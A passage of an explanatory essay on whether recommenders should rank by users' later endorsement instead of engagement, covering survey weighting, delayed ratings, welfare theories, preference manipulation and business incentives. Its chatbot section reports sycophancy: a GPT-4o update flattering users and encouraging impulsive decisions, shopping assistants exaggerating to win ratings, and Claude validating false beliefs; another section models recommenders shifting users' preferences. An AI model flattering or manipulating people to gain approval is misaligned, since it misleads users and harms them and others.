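Forethought also wants occasional interviews, because people find it hard to describe what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 400 people, who each first wrote a description of their ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post would improve or spoil it. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their own description. The others got similar written advice but no interviewer, and their preferences split almost evenly between their old and new feeds. The interview evidently helps, though the experiment measured people's opinions of new feeds, not their opinions after using one for a while.

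Between interviews, users can steer the feed with requests such as "I need something light but not mindless". The system also records what they are naturally drawn to, which items led them to other things they found worthwhile or empty, and when they would rather have been doing chores or taking a nap.

Forethought combines these sources because a system that optimised too hard for any one of them would go wrong. Using only clicks would bring back the videos of strangers shouting in car parks, while using only ratings might fill the feed with pension advice that the user approves of but never opens. If a user keeps opening a certain kind of video and rating it badly, the system has evidence that clicks are misleading here, and perhaps a reason to raise the subject in the next interview.

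Forethought thinks current AI can do each step, but may not do them reliably enough for the whole system to work. It also sees a circular problem, because a good system needs plenty of data about what people value in the long run, but people will only give that data to a system that is already good. It suggests starting with users who want such a feed enough to tolerate clumsy questions, and using occasional in-depth interviews to calibrate predictions made from data that is easier to get.

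### From a few answers to a prediction for everything

A service that asks people to judge its recommendations afterwards should expect most of them not to answer. In 2023 and 2024, the film-rating site MovieLens asked members on its home page how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. People may be readier to judge something they have already watched than to forecast a rating.

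The few people who answer also differ from the rest. Suppose people watch a million videos on an app in a week, and the app later asks about 16,000 of those videos. To avoid pestering heavy users, it asks them about a smaller share of the videos they watched. Heavy users are also less likely to reply.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
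| Questions sent | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Answers | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| "I'm glad I saw it" | 160 | 1,120 | 1,280 |
| Videos each answer stands for | 2,000 | 125 | |
| Estimated videos people were glad of | 320,000 | 140,000 | **460,000** |

Of the 2,000 answers, 64% are favourable. But most came from light users, who watched only a fifth of the videos. If the app weights each answer by the number of videos it represents, the estimate falls to 46%. The weighted estimate depends mostly on the 400 heavy users, so it is only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 640 answers.

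Weighting corrects only for differences the app can measure. Suppose that within both groups, people who were glad they watched a video are twice as likely to answer as people who weren't. Then the true figure is 31%, but the table wouldn't show it. The app could check for this by paying a small random sample enough that nearly everyone in it replies, then comparing their answers with those of the other respondents.

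The app can compare two versions of a feed using average endorsement, but to rank videos it needs a prediction for each one. It can make these predictions with two models. The first is trained on the 2,000 weighted answers to estimate endorsement from what people did during and after a video, such as finishing it, saving it or looking for more by the same person. It then labels the other 998,000 views. The second is trained to predict those labels before anyone presses play, using the topic, the creator and the viewer's history. Netflix fills in late responses in a similar way, and Meta's survey proxy also uses a few answers to make predictions for everyone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers such extrapolation a reasonable alternative to short-term engagement because it starts from what users have said.

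These models can't learn about videos that the feed never shows, so the app has to include some at random. They will also miss things that only the viewer knows. On MovieLens, members' forecasts of their own ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, while the best recommender that Chen, Zheng and Zhu trained on past ratings reached 0.59. Using a member's earlier forecasts about other films did not close the gap. This comparison rests on only 551 forecasts, because members seldom went on to rate the film. But it suggests that even a good model of someone's past answers can't fully replace asking them about the specific item.

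### Anchoring hidden value to one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to measure value without surveys. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommendation and linked it to one action, called the anchor, whose meaning they assumed. They studied Twitter notifications chosen by an algorithm and used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

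Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and users value half of them. They open 250 and press "See less often" on 50, including 30 they had opened. Those 50 can't be a fair sample of the 500 unvalued notifications. If they were, each would stand for ten, and users would have opened 300 unvalued notifications, more than the 250 they opened in total.

The sample is biased because people often open a notification to find out whether they dislike it. To correct this, Milli, Belli and Hardt used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued them. If users opened 20% of the random notifications, they probably also opened about 100 of the 500 unvalued ones. The other 150 of the 250 opened notifications were valued, so opening indicates value 60% of the time. The same method works for other behaviour, such as replies.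 The 30 presses after opening now represent the 100 opened but unvalued notifications, or about 3.3 each, so if three of those users also replied, about ten replies went to unvalued notifications. If there were 100 replies in total, a reply indicates value 90% of the time.

This correction greatly changed the real results, which came from three days of data on millions of users. With no other information, the model estimates a 50% chance that a user values a notification.

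| What the user did | Chance of value, ignoring that people open before they judge | Chance of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

A still simpler model, in which value was the only thing connecting the various behaviours, put nearly all of these chances at zero.

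The method replaces weights that staff choose by hand with weights learned from data, but it relies on other assumptions. The button must carry information about value whatever else the user has done, pressing it must be the last thing they do, and a press must mean the same whether or not they opened the notification first. The method also assumes that every random notification is worthless, which is plainly too strong, and Milli, Belli and Hardt describe that step as a heuristic for a rough estimate.

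The choice of anchor matters more. "Value" in this model means roughly that the user wouldn't press "See less often". Like the negative weights in X's formula, that button doesn't capture later regret, so the model treats even an angry reply as strong evidence of value. Nikita Bier later blamed the reply predictor on the same service for ragebait. A delayed rating might be a better anchor. A service would ask people a week later whether they were glad to have seen a post, assume that those who said yes valued it, and then work out which behaviour goes with such posts. It would still have to correct for differences between the people who answer and those who don't.

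### Inferring value from when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when users return. Each visit to an app makes another visit more likely for a while. In their model, the pull of impulse is strong and fades quickly, while the pull of a worthwhile visit is weaker and lasts longer. If each past visit was t days ago, and the two pulls fade at the rates they used in most of their simulations,

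rate of return = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of (I × 4e^(−4t) + V × e^(−t))

I is the number of extra visits a session eventually causes through impulse, and V is the number it causes through value. In the table below, an evening of arguments has I = 0.4 and V = 0.1, while an evening of guitar lessons has I = 0.1 and V = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after arguments | Extra visits per day after guitar lessons |
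|---|---|---|
| None | **1.70** | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | **0.30** |
| 1 day | 0.07 | **0.15** |
| 2 days | 0.01 | **0.05** |

Both sessions lead to half an extra visit in total, so counting return visits couldn't distinguish them, but the timing of those visits could. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under certain conditions, one can recover both parts for each kind of content. The recommender can then rank by V alone.

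The method requires that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user returned in the past, but real feeds do respond to those return times. The two pulls must also fade at different speeds. When Agarwal and colleagues made the speeds equal, the estimates of what the user valued became very inaccurate. They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved according to the model. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a person who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce, so a service would have to pool data from people who seem alike.

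The basic assumption is that people who keep returning over the long term are getting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever the app shows them. A student who checks Instagram every day for fear of missing out would also look like a satisfied user. Conversely, the most valuable recommendation on a dating app is the one after which the user never returns. Delayed ratings could expose such cases. If people keep coming back for a kind of content but keep saying they regret it, the service shouldn't count their return as a sign of value.

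### How much weight to give endorsement

Once a service can predict endorsement, it has to decide how far to let it override engagement. A simple formula is

score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × predicted endorsement

with both predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the car-park video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for endorsement, and the video on sharpening knives scores 0.3 and 0.9. The knives come out on top once w exceeds 0.43.

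A signal's numerical weight can be a poor guide to its effect on recommendations. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) combine an ordinary engagement score with a score for how well a film fits a user's written request. Adding the raw scores worked badly, probably because their spreads differed so much, so the researchers ranked all the films on each measure and combined the ranks, giving the request a weight of 0.995. Engagement can still affect the result because there are tens of thousands of films. If the two weights add up to one, a film that drops 20,000 places on engagement loses about as much as one that drops 100 places on the request.

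Platforms typically set such weights by A/B test. For endorsement the test would have to run for months, and at the end the service would ask people in each group about a random sample of what they had seen a week earlier. It would need to keep these answers out of the training data, and to question people who had left as well. Otherwise a version that drives away its unhappiest users would look like the best one. The results might look like this:

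| Weight on endorsement (w) | Minutes per day | Share of that time people were glad of | Minutes people were glad of | Users remaining after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **50** | 40% | 20 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 46 | 50% | **23** | **91%** |
| 0.6 | 38 | 58% | 22 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 25 | **60%** | 15 | 84% |

With these invented results, the choice of weight depends on what the company wants. A company that wants the most viewing picks 0, and one that wants the most viewing that people are glad of picks 0.3. A company that wants the least regret without losing users picks 0.6, which gives people one fewer good minute a day than 0.3 but also seven fewer bad ones. *CALMRec* (2026), a proposal for a recommender with a longer horizon, makes the choice explicit. It chooses among weights that meet minimum requirements for delayed satisfaction, diversity and negative feedback, instead of choosing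 weights to maximise clicks, but somebody must still decide what those minimums are.

### Prototypes that follow written wishes

Language models have made one part of Forethought's sketch much easier to build. *Bonsai* (2025) turns a written description into a Bluesky feed. One language model plans which accounts, feeds and searches to draw on, and another checks the posts against the description. The user can adjust the weight given to relevance, recency and popularity.

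Asking a large model about every post is too slow for a big service. In *CTRL-Rec*, large models wrote imaginary requests and judged how well films met them, and a smaller model learned to imitate those judgements from 220,000 examples. The smaller model can compare a new request with the whole catalogue in one quick step. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, another film-rating site, spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the filters alone, and marked about the same share of films as interesting in both sessions. They gave these ratings before watching any of the films.

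*Compass* (2026) puts short prompts for reflection inside the feed. By its measure, 49% of what users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% for people whose controls were on a separate page. It did no better at removing what they wanted to avoid. Users made 73 of their 92 adjustments in the feed, which suggests that people will use controls if they don't have to look for them.

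None of these feeds appears to learn from ratings that people give days later. The closest published system may be BITE, which is for chatbots and is described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026). BITE asks people to judge an answer when they get it and again after it detects a later event that seems related. For example, it might ask about a recipe after the user has had a chance to cook it. A feed could do the same, and would often get a better-informed judgment than by waiting a fixed number of days.

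Researchers could try delayed ratings without a platform's help. Greenwood and Garg (2026) run *Paper Skygest*, a personalised Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers, with more than 1,000 daily users. A feed of that size could ask its readers each week to rate a few papers they had seen the week before, and use the ratings to rank posts for a random half of the readers.

### The Netflix engineer's question

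In a reply to Vendrov and Nixon's post, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender said they didn't know what "aligned" meant for a recommender. The engineer thought the system was already aligned in a basic sense, because people would surely prefer its recommendations to random ones. Beyond that, they saw no way to measure alignment, so they couldn't tell whether a change improved it.

A company only needs to know which of two recommenders serves people better, so it doesn't have to measure alignment on an absolute scale. It can randomly assign people to one or the other, wait, and ask both groups the same question about what they saw. It can also test a single recommender by taking pairs of items a user has seen, asking a week later which one they are gladder to have seen, and counting how often the recommender had ranked that one higher, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

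MovieLens data allow something close to this, with star ratings in place of endorsement. Among the hundred films that the site's recommender ranked highest for each member, its predictions put the member's later ratings in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 70% for members' own forecasts. The engineer's comparison with random recommendations is too easy a test, because the recommender could easily beat a random selection from the whole catalogue and still order its top picks barely better than chance.

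A single survey question would not be enough to measure endorsement. Milli, Belli and Hardt borrow their approach from psychological testing, where researchers also measure things they can't observe directly, such as depression. They would check whether people press a button for the reasons the company assumes, whether the measure agrees with what people say in surveys, and whether more users complain or leave once the company ranks by the measure. In their own study, they mainly checked whether the results were internally plausible, and did not report whether users were better off.

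The engineer also asked what it would mean if Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled. They may not have really wanted Netflix, or they may have described an ideal that bored them. Netflix couldn't tell which from cancellation figures, but it could ask people three months after they left whether they were glad they had. If most were, the old recommender had been keeping them subscribed against their own judgement. If most had subscribed to a rival that showed them thrillers, Netflix had followed their stated wishes too literally.

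## Can people's endorsement be mistaken or manipulated?

Asking former Netflix subscribers whether they are glad they left would help only if people judge their own past well. They sometimes misremember it or say what they think they should. A recommender rewarded for later approval could also change what people approve of.

### Memory and self-presentation

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed painful. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and some more.

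Psychologists explain this by the peak-end rule. People's memory of an episode depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end, and very little on its length. Suppose someone reads insults for half an hour and would rate every minute at −3. If the app then adds ten minutes of dull videos at −1, the evening contains more unpleasantness, but the average of the worst moment and the last one improves from −3 to −2. A company that asked people to rate whole evenings could raise its scores by adding a mild ending to a bad session. This is harder to do when people rate single items, as in Forethought's sketch.

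People's memories of an experience may still deserve some weight. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) found that students' wish to repeat a holiday depended more on how they remembered it than on how they had felt during it. Memory is therefore a good guide to what people will choose, but not necessarily to what is good for them.

Whether the people in the cold-water experiment made a mistake depends on what welfare is. Hedonists hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so the extra 30 seconds made people worse off, whatever they remembered. Informed-desire theories hold that people are well off when they get what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, so the researchers could check for a mistake by explaining that the longer trial includes the shorter one and asking again. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as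 knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Endorsement fits the informed-desire view best, because people know more about a video after watching it than before. A company that accepted hedonism would do better to interrupt people during a session and ask how they feel.

People also give high ratings to things they think they ought to like. When Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs in 2017, its staff explained that subscribers would give five stars to a documentary and three to a silly comedy, and then watch the comedy.

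If a company asks users of two recommenders the same question, any bias that is equal in both groups cancels out when it compares the answers. But the bias may be unequal, because a recommender that shows more documentaries gets more answers that flatter the respondent. Private questionnaires help, since people generally admit more on a form than to an interviewer. The company can also check whether people finish the documentaries they praise. Clicks are less affected by this bias, because few people click to make a good impression.

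### An hour, a week or a year

The date of the question can decide what a recommender promotes. In this invented example, each date puts a different item first.

| Share of viewers who are glad they saw it | After an hour | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | **80%** | 45% | 30% |
| Lesson on budgeting | 55% | **70%** | 40% |
| Notice of an old friend's farewell party | 60% | 60% | **75%** |

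Vendrov, Nixon and others favour judgements made later, expecting time and reflection to improve them. But Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure as time passes, because guilt about indulgence fades while the sense of having missed out grows. A feed trained on answers given after a week might therefore recommend more self-improvement than people would, years later, wish it had.

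The best reply is to let the timing of the question depend on the item, as BITE does with chatbot answers. People can judge a job, for instance, after doing it for some months. The informed-desire view supports waiting until people know the relevant facts, but gives no reason to wait longer. A joke has no later outcome, so an hour may be long enough. Asking after a year is hardly practical for single posts, since people forget nearly all of them, though it could work for a whole service or a big decision.

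A company that asks different people at different times could also rely most on items whose ratings stay consistent over time. Where the ratings conflict, it still has to choose which date's ratings to use, and it should at least publish that date.

### When the recommender changes the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if an AI system exposed him to them. Suppose a video app can do this in a week. Bob rates the first week's conspiracy videos at −100. By the second week he believes the theories and rates more such videos at +100. If the app doesn't show him conspiracy videos, he rates it 0 each week.

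| | Bob's rating in week 1 | Bob's rating in week 2 | Total if the app asks each week | Total if it asks about both weeks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show conspiracy videos | −100 | +100 | 0 | **+200** |

If the app asks for Bob's endorsement every week, converting him gains it nothing in the first two weeks but benefits it from the third week on. If it asks only at the end, converting him benefits it immediately, because by the time he answers he no longer objects. Asking later therefore makes the problem worse, even though the delay was supposed to make endorsement wiser than a click. According to Carroll and colleagues, judging everything by a person's final standards gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

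A recommender that only predicts how Bob, as he is now, would judge each video isn't rewarded for changing him. But if the company also runs six-month A/B tests and keeps whichever version gets the most endorsement, it could unintentionally select one that turns people into contented believers.

The ratings can't show whether a change is bad. A boy who hates his first violin lessons and later loves playing could give the same ratings as Bob. The answer depends partly on one's theory of welfare. A hedonist would not object to Bob's change if he is happier as a believer. An informed-desire theorist would object, because Bob's approval rests on false beliefs and would presumably disappear if he learned the facts, while the violinist's would not. An objective-list theorist would count the loss of knowledge against the app however Bob felt about it.

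### Estimating and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to detect such changes before a company launches a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose to infer each user's preferences and learn how those preferences change. They then use it to simulate how the same users would change under the new recommender.

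They compare the result with changes they consider fairly safe, using two benchmarks. The first is the preferences users started with, and the second is the preferences users would have developed if the feed had picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender has to find items that score well by both benchmarks and by the user's current preferences.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table shows how well the items these users chose suited three versions of their preferences when the recommender optimised long-term engagement.

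| | Preferences the user ended up with | Preferences at the start | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

Without the penalty, the recommender moved simulated users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy, and they then chose items that would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty fixed most of this but cut engagement by 30%. In a more realistic version, where the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users, the penalty cut engagement by 14%.

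Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The results therefore show that the penalty can work, but not how much real recommenders manipulate people. A random feed also influences people. The penalty discourages both bad changes and welcome ones, such as acquiring a taste for opera.

The same idea could protect a target based on endorsement from manipulation. A company could keep some users on a chronological feed, show them a sample of what the new feed recommends, and ask whether they are glad to have seen it. If only the new feed's own users approve, the feed may have produced the approval. This would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove manipulation, because earlier recommendations can teach users things that make later ones useful, as the first eleven lessons of a guitar course do for the twelfth.

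### Which self's standards should count

A company that wants to rule out bad influence has to say whose standards it is using. The 2024 paper compares eight answers, including these six.

| Whose standards count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing people pays if the system has time to collect their later approval |
| The person at the end | They may approve of whatever changed them |
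| The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people develop further than they would have alone |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, unanimously | The system may have to do nothing |

Relying on a person's original wishes can leave them miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant pushes him into poetry to serve this ambition. He hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because his earlier self would have wanted that.

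The unanimous rule protects Bob, since his original self vetoes the conspiracy videos, but it would also forbid the violin lessons. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight answers either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and they suspect there is no neat solution. They remain cautiously hopeful because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

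Friends ask beforehand. Someone who signs up for violin lessons, unlike Bob, has asked to change. A recommender could give a person's later approval more weight if they had already said they wanted to change in that way. That would not solve the poet's problem, so he would also need an easy way to change his mind.

### Chatbots that learned to flatter

Chatbots give the clearest evidence of what training on approval can do. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

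OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o because users in A/B tests liked it, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. The company began to withdraw it within days. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

If that diagnosis is right, feedback given later should work better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants in *RLHS*. They argue that a user's immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen next, and that an assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. They trained one assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution they needed. A language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings during training.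 Then 200 people each shopped with one of the assistants for an item that had to meet a set requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before they learned the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating afterwards | 2.65 | **3.71** |
| Rate of regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | **23%** |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they saw what they had bought. This is the best experimental evidence for waiting, but the conditions were favourable. Buyers learned in the same session whether the product met the requirement, and the requirement never changed. Outcomes in real life are seldom so clear. Seeing them also corrects only factual mistakes, and Bob's standards have changed too.

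*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, typically with complaints such as "It wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated, and appeared to act on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most kept their beliefs. A later survey would detect much of the harm in the first group, but most users in the second would report being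 satisfied. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they will have missed people who changed their minds later.

Another experiment found a harm that people might never connect with the chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. Throughout the study, users of the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

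They spent as much time with other people as before. According to the researchers, the chatbot came close to making them feel as well understood as their friends and family did, which made time with friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison. Someone who enjoys an evening with friends a little less has no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot is the cause. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

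Discovering the flattery can itself cause regret. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes people who lost confidence in their own work when they realised the chatbot's praise had been empty. Others still valued the validation, and one credited it with improving their mental health.

Users therefore regret some of what they first rated well, mainly when they can see the consequences. None of these studies reports asking people again weeks later about the same conversations, which would test endorsement directly. Until someone does, a company that trains on later approval should also track outcomes that users may not connect with the service, such as how satisfied they are with their friendships.

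### People who never get asked

A user can be sincerely and permanently glad of something that hurts somebody else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those whose actions were endorsed became more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

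The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often. That person is also harmed when the user doesn't apologise, but doesn't rate the conversation. Asking the user to rate the advice a year later may not help either, since someone who has lost a friend over a quarrel may be even more grateful for advice that blamed the friend.

Recommenders have the same problem. Suppose a neighbourhood app shows a video that names a local man as a thief, and 900 of the 1,000 people who see it are glad of the warning. If the man is innocent, the app has ruined his reputation even though 90% of viewers endorsed the video. Endorsement can also reward hostility. The Twitter audit found that when posts were ranked by what readers wanted to see, the ranking removed posts from their political opponents more than it removed hostility towards those opponents.

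Engagement metrics leave out the accused man too, so this objection isn't a reason to prefer them to endorsement. It does show that endorsement can't be the only target. When the people affected use the service, the company can ask them too. A dating app could count an introduction as a success only if both people were glad of it, and a job site could ask the employer as well as the new employee. The company needs separate rules for effects on people who don't use the service, as YouTube has for misleading videos that viewers enjoy. Theories of welfare don't settle how strict such rules should be, because they concern what is good for each person, not how to weigh one person's good against another's.

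### Is it paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. Removing the false accusation is not paternalism, because the rule protects someone other than the viewer. But consider a nurse who comes home from a twelve-hour shift and wants to watch videos of strangers shouting at each other. If the app shows her a documentary instead, because last month she said she regretted watching such videos, she could fairly ask why the app should decide for her.

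The defence is that the app applies her standards and not its own. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, likewise say that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. If the app's managers showed her documentaries because they thought watching them would improve her, they would need an objective-list theory of what is good for her and a reason why they should be the ones to apply it. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system which replaces a person's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even when the intentions behind it are good.

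This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the company has decided that the nurse's judgement from last month counts for more than her judgement tonight. She may be right that tonight is different, and if she has never answered a survey, the app is relying on the regrets of people who resemble her.

A company that ranks by engagement makes a similar decision in the other direction. It chooses which actions count and how much, and lets what a user does when tired determine what she is shown later, when she is rested. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this serves her impulsive self at the expense of the self that decides whether to open the app. Calling the result her free choice ignores how much the company shaped it. Engagement does have the advantage of responding at once if she changes her mind.

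The charge of paternalism therefore applies less to the choice of endorsement than to how firmly the company imposes it. Few users change settings, so the default target will decide what most people see. The company can still tell users what the feed aims at and include a "not tonight" button that brings back the car parks for the evening. If many people press the button and are still glad they did a week later, the company has given their earlier regrets too much weight.

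## Who would have a reason to run such a recommender?

Forethought considers the incentives "challenging" but not insurmountable. It argues that people should prefer a recommender built on endorsement, at least on reflection, so a good one could attract users even if existing platforms resisted it. If such systems drew away enough users, the big platforms would have to respond.

Griffith accepts that AI could probably predict what people will be glad of a week later, but doubts that this would change anything. If a platform adopted a recommender with this aim, its users might become happier, better informed and 30% less active. They would then see 30% fewer ads, revenue would fall by 30%, and a product manager would be told to "balance" the new aim against engagement. Griffith sees three ways to avoid this. Somebody who benefits from the user's success could pay, as employers did on Griffith's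 job site. The law could change the incentives, or users could learn to pay for better recommendations themselves.

They disagree mainly about how much a preference "on reflection" is worth in a market. People who always acted on their considered preferences would have little need for a recommender that respects those preferences, and people who don't may still open the worse feed late at night even if they would rather have the better one. But people can choose a feed once, when they are calm, and leave the setting alone, whereas they choose videos all evening. Forethought's case is strongest where people can make that single choice and somebody earns money when they do.

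### When retention is enough of a reason

A platform funded by advertising could gain from optimising for endorsement if users then stayed for more years, much as Netflix gains when subscribers cancel later. Suppose a user brings in $40 a year and 20% of users leave each year, so the average user stays five years and generates $200 in total. A feed that cuts viewing by 30%, as in Griffith's example, lowers yearly revenue per user to $28. The platform then breaks even only if the share of users leaving each year also falls by 30%, to 14%. In general, a feed that reduces viewing by some percentage has to reduce departures by at least the same percentage, and by more if the company values later revenue less than immediate revenue.

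In the invented six-month test of different weights on endorsement, a weight of 0.3 cut viewing by 8% and departures by 10%, so a patient company would earn about 2% more from each user. A weight of 0.6 cut viewing by 24% and left departures at their original level. Under this rule the company would reject the higher weight, although it would spare each user another seven minutes of regretted viewing a day.

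Real platforms may have even less to gain. Jonathan Stray, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, said that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who return for months or years are probably getting something out of it. If so, a platform has a reason to add some endorsement to its scoring formula but not to replace engagement. Meta's experiments with survey questions fit this pattern, since Meta built into its ranking the question that best predicted whether people would return.

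Retention gives a company the strongest reason to optimise for endorsement when users notice that they regret the time they spend on its product and leave for an alternative that is easy to switch to. This might be true of a new video app with several rivals, but not of Instagram users who stay for fear of missing out, subscribers who forget to cancel, or a dating app whose satisfied customers leave.

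Even where optimising for endorsement would be profitable, the profit may come too late for the people deciding whether to do it. Moehring and colleagues point out that a change can reduce daily minutes of use for months before satisfaction and retention improve. A manager judged on quarterly results has good reason to stop the experiment before then.

### Add-ons and independent feeds

Someone other than the platform could supply the recommender. Schleef's *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026) traces the idea to Resnick and Varian, who in 1997 imagined shops and recommenders as separate companies. Fukuyama and co-authors revived it in 2020 under the name "middleware".

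A browser extension can already rerank a feed without the platform's consent. When someone opens a social network in a desktop browser, the extension reads the posts that the site has sent, scores them by its own formula and rearranges them on the page. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes such a tool, built for research because platforms limit what they test for fear of lawsuits and lost revenue. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a later experiment in which polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations without a loss of engagement. The effect on polarisation is tiny, and polarisation is different from regret, but the engagement result means that an outsider's ranking need not make people bored enough to leave.

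Extensions can also add posts to a feed, as one did in an experiment on X, but they don't work inside phone apps, and they break when the site changes its code. Griffith and Forethought both expect resistance. Griffith predicts that if an add-on improved Instagram for users at advertisers' expense, the company would soon notice the effect in its figures, send legal threats and change its terms of service.

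The platform's loss can be small. If a user brings in $40 a year and an add-on cuts their viewing by 30%, the platform loses $12 a year, which the user could cover by paying a dollar a month. But $40 is a world average, and Americans bring in several times as much. People willing to pay for a better feed may also be the ones advertisers most want to reach.

Bluesky cooperates with outsiders who want to run their own recommenders. Its posts are public, and outsiders can receive them as a continuous stream. The operator of a custom feed runs a server that picks posts from the stream. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the server and displays the posts in its own app. The user needs no extension, and the feed works on a phone. *Paper Skygest*, the feed of academic papers, reaches its thousand or so daily readers this way.

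Bluesky therefore gives operators the access they need, but they have to pay for the server and any AI model that reads the posts, and most feeds bring in nothing. One enthusiast can afford that for a thousand readers, and Forethought suggests starting in roughly this way, with a recommender for oneself or one's community. An operator with a million readers would need income, and selling sponsored posts would bring back advertisers' influence. A Bluesky feed also can't recommend a video posted only on TikTok.

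### What people would pay for a better algorithm

If users are to pay, they must be able to tell a better recommender from a worse one. Schleef tested whether people can do this with 284 Americans, using lotteries in place of products. Each lottery paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. Schleef first measured how much risk each person liked, then showed them lists of ten lotteries to choose from.

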